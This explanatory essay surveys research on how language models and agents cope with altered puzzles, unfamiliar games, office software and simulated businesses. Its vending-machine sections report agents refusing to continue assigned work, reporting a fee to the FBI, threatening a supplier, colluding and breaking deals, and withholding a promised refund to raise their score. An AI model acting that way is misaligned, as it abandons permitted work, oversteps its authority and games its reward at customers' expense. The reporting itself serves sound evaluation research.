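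Those experiments are tightly controlled, but they gave the models little opportunity to learn general operations. A model that sees only three pairs of operations can score perfectly in training without learning each operation separately, whereas a model trained on web text sees the same operation in thousands of settings. The failures with length have a similar explanation, because the model had seen only strings of length four. When the researchers packed the training text to expose the model to a range of lengths, it did better on new ones.

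Some of the format changes also altered the problem itself, which rewording a request would not do. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a different string, and the inserted symbol was one the model had never seen in training.

Zhao and colleagues answer the objection about size by noting that models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) all failed in similar ways, as did two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But those two had just been trained on a narrow set of puzzles in a fixed format. Their failures show what this training did to them, and much less about how they would respond to the same puzzle explained in English. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language.

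The model also quickly learned to solve puzzles with the missing pair when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of further training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that success depends on similar examples. It also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to solve these puzzles, which would matter to a company that can collect a few examples of an unusual case before deploying an agent.

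### Arithmetic in base 9

Commercial models are more relevant to agents, but researchers have to guess which version of a task is familiar to the model. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treated the usual version of 11 tasks as the familiar one and altered each task by changing one assumption that people normally take for granted.

One task was addition in unusual number bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, and "10" stands for nine, so the same sum is 100. The method is still to add columns and carry, but the carry happens at nine instead of ten. In other tasks, the researchers asked for programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, or set up chess games with the knights and bishops swapped.

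A model could fail such a task because it misunderstood the new assumption, so the researchers added simple checks, such as asking which number comes next in the new base. GPT-4 mostly passed these checks. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but did much worse in base 9, even when it wrote out its reasoning. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. McCoy and colleagues found the same advantage for common versions in their cipher tests.

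GPT-4 still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual conditions. Their conclusion is more moderate than the one Zhao and colleagues drew from their letter puzzles, and it better fits the evidence about how models work internally.

### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

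GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, became a standard test of mathematical reasoning after its release in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of the problems, and many people suspected that the problems were in the models' training data.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple tested this suspicion in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 of the problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the strongest models lost very little. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and new versions, so it could not have been relying on memorised answers.

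The researchers also thought it a bad sign that a model's score varied by several points from one set of 100 questions to the next. Some of this variation is due to chance. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, even if every version is equally hard for it.

Scores fell much further when the researchers added a statement that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, scores fell to about 63% for GPT-4o and about 77% for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

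School problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so the habit of using every number nearly always works. Agents, however, usually receive information they don't need. When an airline's agent looks up a reservation, for example, it receives the whole record, most of which has nothing to do with the customer's request.

### Planning with disguised words

Blocksworld is an old planning problem in which a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. A program can check whether each action in a proposed plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

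Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University disguised this problem by changing its vocabulary. In "Mystery Blocksworld", the arm might "attack" or "feast" instead of picking up or unstacking. The instructions still state when each action is possible and what it does, so the two problems have the same structure. A conventional planning program solves both equally well because it uses the names only as labels.

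*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems after seeing one example, but about 4% of the disguised problems. GPT-4 had evidently relied on the words' normal meanings and on the many descriptions of stacked blocks in its training text.

A year later, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the test with o1-preview. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When they replaced the misleading words with random strings of characters, it solved 37.3%. This score may be lower because o1-preview had already seen examples of the misleading version, which had been public for some time. Each of these scores is far above GPT-4's 4%, but a planning program would have scored 100% on all three versions.

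*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, tested newer models on harder problems. It compared GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a well-established planning program, on 360 tasks from eight areas, including Blocksworld. GPT-5 solved 205 of the tasks and LAMA solved 204. The researchers then replaced every name with meaningless characters. LAMA's result stayed the same, while GPT-5's fell to 152. The other two models also solved fewer tasks, but the researchers note that the losses were smaller than those reported for earlier models.

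GPT-4 lost nearly nine tenths of its successes when the words changed, o1-preview lost a little under half with the misleading words, and GPT-5 lost about a quarter. The tasks differ, so we can't read these figures as a single trend. But GPT-5 couldn't have solved 152 tasks with meaningless names just by recalling how people usually describe blocks or deliveries. It must have worked largely from the rules it was given, though familiar words still helped.

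This kind of change is common in business software. A company might name its cancellation tool "proc_47" and its fare classes "K2" and "K3". Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would do better with meaningful names.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also make a problem bigger without changing its wording or rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, used this method and led to an unusually public argument.

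The models attempted four puzzles, including a version of Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

The researchers tested models that write a long chain of thought, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model did well on small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten discs. Near the size at which they failed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct algorithm made little difference. The researchers took these results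 as evidence that the models had no general way of solving such problems.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus. He later said he had intended it as a joke, but people took its objections seriously, and some of the objections were right.

One objection was that the models had run out of tokens. The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 per answer. If one move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 13 discs needs roughly 82,000, so no model could have passed the tests with 15 or 20 discs. Some models also stopped early and wrote that the full list of moves would be too long. But a solution for ten discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, and one for eight discs about 2,500. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not why the collapse began on smaller ones.

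Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs made up of a client and a bodyguard have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another pair's bodyguard unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible. The Apple researchers included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures, a mistake that invalidates their results for large River Crossing puzzles.

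It doesn't affect the smaller puzzles, however. In River Crossing, three pairs can cross in 11 trips, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made an illegal move after about four. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same model could get about 100 moves right in a row. The Apple researchers suggested that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks. If so, the model's familiarity with a puzzle affected its performance more than the number of moves required.

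Lawsen's remaining objection was that writing out thousands of moves tests whether a model can sustain a long output more than whether it can reason. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, they wrote it correctly. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, though they may have memorized it from textbooks. For an agent that can run programs, it may not matter whether the model recalled the algorithm or worked it out.

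Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues then reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the models would not run out of space for their answers. The models still began to fail at around eight discs. On River Crossing, the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

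That second result is less impressive than it sounds. A crossing with so many pairs requires a boat that holds at least four people. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so everyone stays with their own bodyguard, and the same three-line routine works for any number of pairs. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is much smaller but harder to solve.

The Apple researchers were therefore right that these models failed on puzzles well within their output limits, but wrong about how much their largest puzzles could prove. They tested models from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are no guide to where current models fail. The dispute did show that size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a bigger puzzle can require more work, be less familiar, or just repeat an easy routine more times.

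### Simple questions, asked again and again

By late 2026, the leading models rarely failed on short, simple problems, and researchers had begun to study how consistently they succeeded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with text only and some with pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

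*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam made up of 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models answered each question six times and could not search the web or run code. Under the strictest measure, a form of pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each (16 correct answers in total).

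Pass^4 is a strict standard. With the usual method of estimating it, one wrong answer in six attempts cuts a question's score to 33%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra performed best. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, solved every family at least once, and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. On this last measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Even the lowest-scoring models solved nearly every family at least once, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

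GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. If they had been spread at random, the model would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16), but it did so in 92.4%. Across all families, the average was 0.35 wrong answers out of 16. All the mistakes occurred in the 7.6% of families that the model failed, so a failed family had about 4.6 wrong answers on average. The model was therefore usually right even in the families it failed. One difficult variant could produce this result, and so could occasional mistakes on several variants.

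Kelly and colleagues selected their questions for model failures. They used mistakes that people had shared on social media to decide which skills to test, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were versions available in May and June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often a model would fail on a simple question chosen at random, which is presumably much less often. Later models may also score higher because the questions weren't selected for their failures. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress over the previous six months.

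The exam also differs from the earlier tests because its original questions were as new as the variants, so failing one variant doesn't show that the model had memorised the others. The exam measures whether success on one question carries over to others that a person would consider the same, and for the best models it nearly always does.

### Why pictures cause most of the mistakes

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Faisal reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths, and another 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. We would expect this if the mistake happens before the reasoning begins. A model can correct a wrong sum by checking its written steps, but rereading its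 description of a picture won't reveal a mug it missed.

Results were similar in a second test, though scores were much lower. Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian asked 25 models about unstated facts in images and videos, such as whether a car would fit through a gap or who in a room held unspoken authority. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, managed 53.6%, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report. Scale Labs attributed 94% of the mistakes to vision and 5% to logic. That division may be too neat, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether it didn't detect a clue or didn't recognise the clue's importance.

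Some of the text questions in Humanity's First Exam closely resemble the older tests. Eight families of questions require the model to manipulate symbols by rule and ignore their meaning, much like the disguised planning problems. Another 13 involve instructions that go against what the model would normally write. Mistakes are concentrated in the picture questions, which suggests that the leading models now handle short text problems of this kind fairly well. This should help an agent that reads a database as text more than one that operates a website from screenshots.

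### People also reason better about familiar things

People also reason worse about unfamiliar material, so a fall in performance doesn't prove that a system can't reason. Psychologists have known this about people since the 1960s, when Peter Wason invented a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

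Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students a version of the task with the same logic but a familiar subject. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the students had to decide whom to check. Almost three quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the person below the age limit, while hardly any solved the abstract version.

Beliefs affect how people judge arguments, too. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from the statements before them. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 10% when it was unbelievable.

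In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of problem to people and to several language models. The models' results were much like the people's, and both did better when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. This weakens the case for concluding, from failures on altered problems, that models only imitate reasoning. A person who fails the card puzzle can still learn the rule and apply it, so the failure doesn't show that they only ever imitate reasoning.

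People also make mistakes on easy questions. For each original question in Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four human raters gave the right answer, but the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%. A person who made random mistakes at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because many of their mistakes come from inattention and they can correct these if they look again.

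The comparison with a human clerk fails when the vocabulary changes but the rules are fully spelled out. A clerk who has learned an airline's cancellation procedure would soon get used to a tool with a meaningless name and use it as before. GPT-5 was given the complete rules but still produced a quarter fewer successful plans when the names changed.

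## What happens when an agent enters an environment it has not seen?

In the planning tests, GPT-5 had the complete rules before it began, but an agent in a new environment often has to discover them. If the airline's cancellation tool starts returning "pending", for example, the agent has to find out what this means by acting, perhaps by looking up the reservation again a minute later. It has to remember the answer when the next customer arrives and drop its old assumption that a cancellation is complete once the tool replies.

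When a model answers an altered question, everything it needs is in the text and it only has to reply once, but what an agent learns in an environment depends on what it does. If it never looks up the reservation again, it won't find out that the refund is still pending. Its actions also have consequences that it can't always undo.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small computer games built to test how agents handle unfamiliar environments. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. A model gets little more than the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

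Every game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine the mechanisms that the player has already discovered. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

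Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them had finished. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each game. A typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

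Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are considerably harder than the public ones and share few mechanisms with them. Most outside researchers can't access the private games, so *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026), which test new ways of equipping a model for these games, used the 25 public ones. Scores on the public games are not comparable with the official scores.

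### How efficiency enters the score

A player who tries everything at random may eventually win, so the foundation also counts actions. For each level, it finds h, the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in n actions scores (h/n)², with a small bonus for using fewer than h, and an agent that doesn't complete it scores zero. If h is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

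Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that finishes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the median person.

The human baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is harder to match than the average tester's performance. But the scoring favors models in one way: only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning between moves without losing points.

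### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the semi-private leaderboard with 0.50%. If every game had five levels, an agent could get about that score by finishing only the tutorial level, at human speed, in four of the 55 games. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's page of the same name. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model.

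Astra kept notes on each game in its own shorthand. One note recorded the coordinates of three controls and what each did. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, model the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. An agent using the airline's altered tool also has to form an explanation and check it against the next result.

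This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's argument in March that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and where training could reward correct answers automatically. Astra had not encountered the semi-private games, and the designers had tried to make general knowledge useless.

Astra may have encountered similar games, though. The foundation suspects that models had encountered puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, which used coloured grids. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A developer could generate millions of lookalike games and train a model on them without seeing a private one. Outsiders can't check whether any developer has done so. Astra's score therefore shows that it can work out the rules of a new game of this kind, but not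 how unfamiliar this kind of game was to it.

### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

On launch day, Astra also scored 99.9% on the same semi-private games with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

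In July, OpenAI researchers had already looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, running without these features, had an official score of only 7.8%. They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It still had its past moves and brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% by OpenAI's own measurement.

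The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The article was right to correct the comparison, but its title overstates the harness's effect. Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment and still reached only 38.3% on easier games. The adapter also gave Astra no rules or hints, so anything Astra knew about a game's rules came from playing it or from training.

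We can see the effect of memory more clearly by comparing the two harnesses at the same reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From low effort upwards, more reasoning narrowed the gap, perhaps because Astra could reconstruct some of what it had lost. The top row is puzzling because the adapter added more than 60 points, even though it should have little to preserve when a model does no private reasoning. Compaction may explain much of this gain, but ARC Prize did not report testing each feature separately.

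Which score measures the model's own ability depends on whether we count memory as part of that ability. The human testers remembered their earlier thoughts, so in that respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard harness measures the narrower but still useful skill of writing down everything the model will need later. An agent needs this skill whenever it hands a case to another agent or to a person who can't read its private reasoning.

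The same model could look nearly perfect or fail a third of the test, depending on what its harness kept. At maximum effort, the semi-private test cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter, which also produced the better result.

A harness made for particular games differs from a general memory aid. Researchers at Duke University developed such a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. The first result shows that the model could read the grid well enough to win once someone had given it a good strategy. The second shows that such help does not reliably transfer to other games.

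ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent that serves an airline's customers works in a less predictable environment.

### Computer tasks with and without a recipe

Office software is closer to what most agents do. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, such as adding a line to a note or setting an alarm, and ran the same models in three harnesses. The plainest one gives the model screenshots and lets it control the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several roles, such as planning and writing code, and can run programs. OpenClaw can also run programs, and it comes with a library of "skills", which are ready-made instructions for particular applications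 and services, such as how to manage Apple Notes by typing commands.

The researchers then separated the tasks that OpenClaw's recipes covered from those they didn't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 had these success rates:

| Harness | Recipe exists | No recipe | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 89.4% | 45.6% | 43.8 |
| AgentS3 | 84.3% | 48.8% | 35.5 |
| Screenshots only | 55.9% | 16.2% | 39.7 |

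Fu and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw's lead came mainly from its recipes and largely disappeared without them. With Claude, its lead over AgentS3 did turn into a small deficit on tasks without a recipe, but its lead over the screenshot agent was 33.5 points on tasks with a recipe and 29.4 points on tasks without one. OpenClaw's ability to run programs probably explains much of its lead over the screenshot agent.

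The paper also reports that five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with screenshots alone on tasks without a recipe. Two of those five were InternVL models that couldn't write tool calls in the format OpenClaw requires, so they failed every task, with or without a recipe. Two others scored less than three points lower with OpenClaw. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, which scored 33.8% with OpenClaw and 45.6% with screenshots alone.

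Most of Claude's fall from 89.4% to 45.6% must come from the tasks themselves rather than the lack of a familiar recipe, because the screenshot agent never had any recipes and its success rate fell by almost as much. Subtracting the screenshot agent's fall from OpenClaw's leaves only about 4 points to attribute to the recipes. The same subtraction gives 22 points for GPT-5.4, so the recipes may matter much more for some models than for others.

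Even those 22 points don't measure how far the tasks were from the model's training data. The harness supplies recipes as text during the task, so a model may have no recipe for an application it knows well from training, or have one for a program it has never encountered. Running OpenClaw on the same tasks without its recipes would show what they contribute, but not how familiar the tasks were.

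### A vending machine and a late delivery

ARC-AGI-3's games are deliberately strange, but agents also failed in a mostly ordinary setting because they had misunderstood one detail. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agent found suppliers, ordered goods by email and set prices. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, filled the machine and collected the cash. Each model had five attempts of up to 2,000 messages.

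Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One person, who tried the task for five hours, finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its sales and found that they rose at weekends. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it sold nothing.

The trouble began when Sonnet assumed that an order had already arrived and told its worker to fill the machine. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected arrival date, but the goods could arrive later that day, after Sonnet had started work. The storeroom was still empty, so the worker reported errors. Sonnet treated these as a fault in the system instead of waiting for the email announcing the delivery or checking the storeroom again later.

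The business would fail if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but Sonnet's second mistake was to think it would fail after ten days without a sale. As that deadline approached, it searched for a support team and wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed, and announced that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the fee. Sonnet considered the business closed, so it called the charge unauthorised and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime.

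Sonnet refused when the harness prompted it to continue. In later messages it declared the business dead, citing the laws of physics in one of them. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Several other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary text for about 1,300 messages instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, at one point giving him one second to respond. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but later noticed that the delivery email had arrived after it first tried to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

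The misunderstanding was small, and a new employee might make it too. The models ruined the runs by explaining each new result in a way that preserved the original mistake. A full memory doesn't explain these failures well, since Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.17 across nine models) between the day a model's context filled up and the day it stopped selling.

### Later results on the vending test

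These models were from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, Gemini 3 $5,478 and GPT-5.2 $3,591.

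In August 2026, Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* that Claude Opus 5 had finished a simulated year with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But these models were competing with one another on the same street, so we can't treat the difference from the earlier $8,017 as progress on the same task. Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7.

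The leading models have evidently become much better at keeping a business going. An earlier agent reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI and stopped working, while a leading model can now finish the year with $11,000. That is still far from the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn, though no person is known to have achieved this.

A higher balance does not always mean better judgement. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it because the score counted only money.

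### Is the environment unfamiliar or just difficult?

An agent can fail in a new environment because the environment is unlike its training data, or because the task would be hard for it anyway. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to change one and hold the other constant.

ARC-AGI-3 partly controls for difficulty by testing people on its games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so the games aren't difficult for people the way research mathematics is. But people have a lifetime of practice with objects that move, collide and block one another. A game that is easy for them may be hard for a model because the model has trouble perceiving it, even if the rules are no more unfamiliar than those of other games.

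*DiG-bench* (2026) addresses this problem with text games. The paper also converts five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text to see how hard the puzzles are without the visual part, though the text versions don't reproduce the logic exactly because some of it is spatial. For its main games, DiG-bench compares a model's progress with and without the rules. A model that wins only when it has the rules can carry out the plan but has trouble discovering what the plan should be.

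That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because finding out the rules is extra work in any game. One could also hide the rules of games that are common in the training data. If a model worked out a disguised version of noughts and crosses but failed on an equally simple invented game, the difference would show the effect of unfamiliarity.

An agent could also play the same game twice. The foundation already does something similar with its human data, comparing people's best first attempts with the fewest actions needed by someone who knows the game to measure how many extra actions exploring takes. If an agent needed many more actions than people on its first attempt but about the same number on its second, its problem would be the new environment and not the difficulty of the moves.

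The vending test has no such control. Its final balance depends on negotiation, arithmetic, memory and the handling of surprises. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, partly addresses this by also measuring how well an agent runs each site, because final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The original test's instructions could be changed to state that goods arrive in the afternoon. If Sonnet then ran the business well every time, the unfamiliar delivery schedule would have been the cause of its earlier failures. If it failed after some other small surprise, the weakness would be in how it handles surprises in general.

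## Why do errors grow over many steps?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vending business failed because the model misread one delivery and then based many later decisions on that mistake. Longer tasks are riskier for any worker because each step is another chance to go wrong. An agent's mistakes can also make later steps harder by putting it in situations that its training data may not have covered.

### The arithmetic of small risks

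Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. If p is 99%, the agent has a 97% chance of completing the three steps of the airline task but only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

A task is equally likely to succeed or fail when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999.

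By the same formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain would hardly show on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### LeCun's argument and the possibility of repair

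Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to tokens in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

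The mathematics is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. For a model to have an even chance of being correct after 10,000 tokens, no more than about one token in 14,000 could contain an error that ruins the answer. Yet models now regularly reach correct answers after chains of thought that long. Most tokens are either easy to predict or have harmless alternatives, and a model that writes a wrong sum can correct it a few lines later.

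An agent can complete much longer tasks if it repairs its mistakes. If it gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 causes lasting damage. It then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without lasting damage, compared with 69 if it repairs nothing. The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it attributes the growth in that length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

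LeCun's argument is stronger when an agent can't undo its mistakes or doesn't notice them. The airline's cancellation tool triggers a refund immediately, so the agent has to catch a misread booking time before it calls the tool.

### How a mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation

The formula also assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next step harder. Suppose the airline's agent misreads the booking time and promises a refund that the rules don't allow. The customer thanks the agent and asks when the money will arrive. Competent staff rarely make this mistake, so records of their work contain few examples of how to correct it.

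Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before language models became agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Recordings of a careful driver may not include the view from the edge of the road, so a car trained on them may have no example of how to steer back if it drifts there.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this could get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that, in the situations the expert encounters, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each of T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make εT of them on average. In the worst case, it never finds its way back and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of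 mistakes is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of T. With ε at 1%, a task of 10 steps could produce 0.55 mistakes on average instead of 0.1, and a task of 20 steps could produce 2.1 instead of 0.2.

This quadratic growth is an upper limit, and later work showed when learners can avoid it. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert states what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections too. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss once the expert takes over again, the total loss grows in proportion to uεT, so doubling the length T only doubles it. For a car that drifts slightly, u is small, but if the car goes over a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps left, and the total loss can again grow with the square of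 the length.

Even pure copying does not always make errors grow quadratically. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners trained to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, which is also how language models learn to predict text. If the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then for a fixed number of demonstrations the error grows no faster than the number of steps. One way to understand this is that longer demonstrations contain more examples, so they expose more of the learner's mistakes during training.

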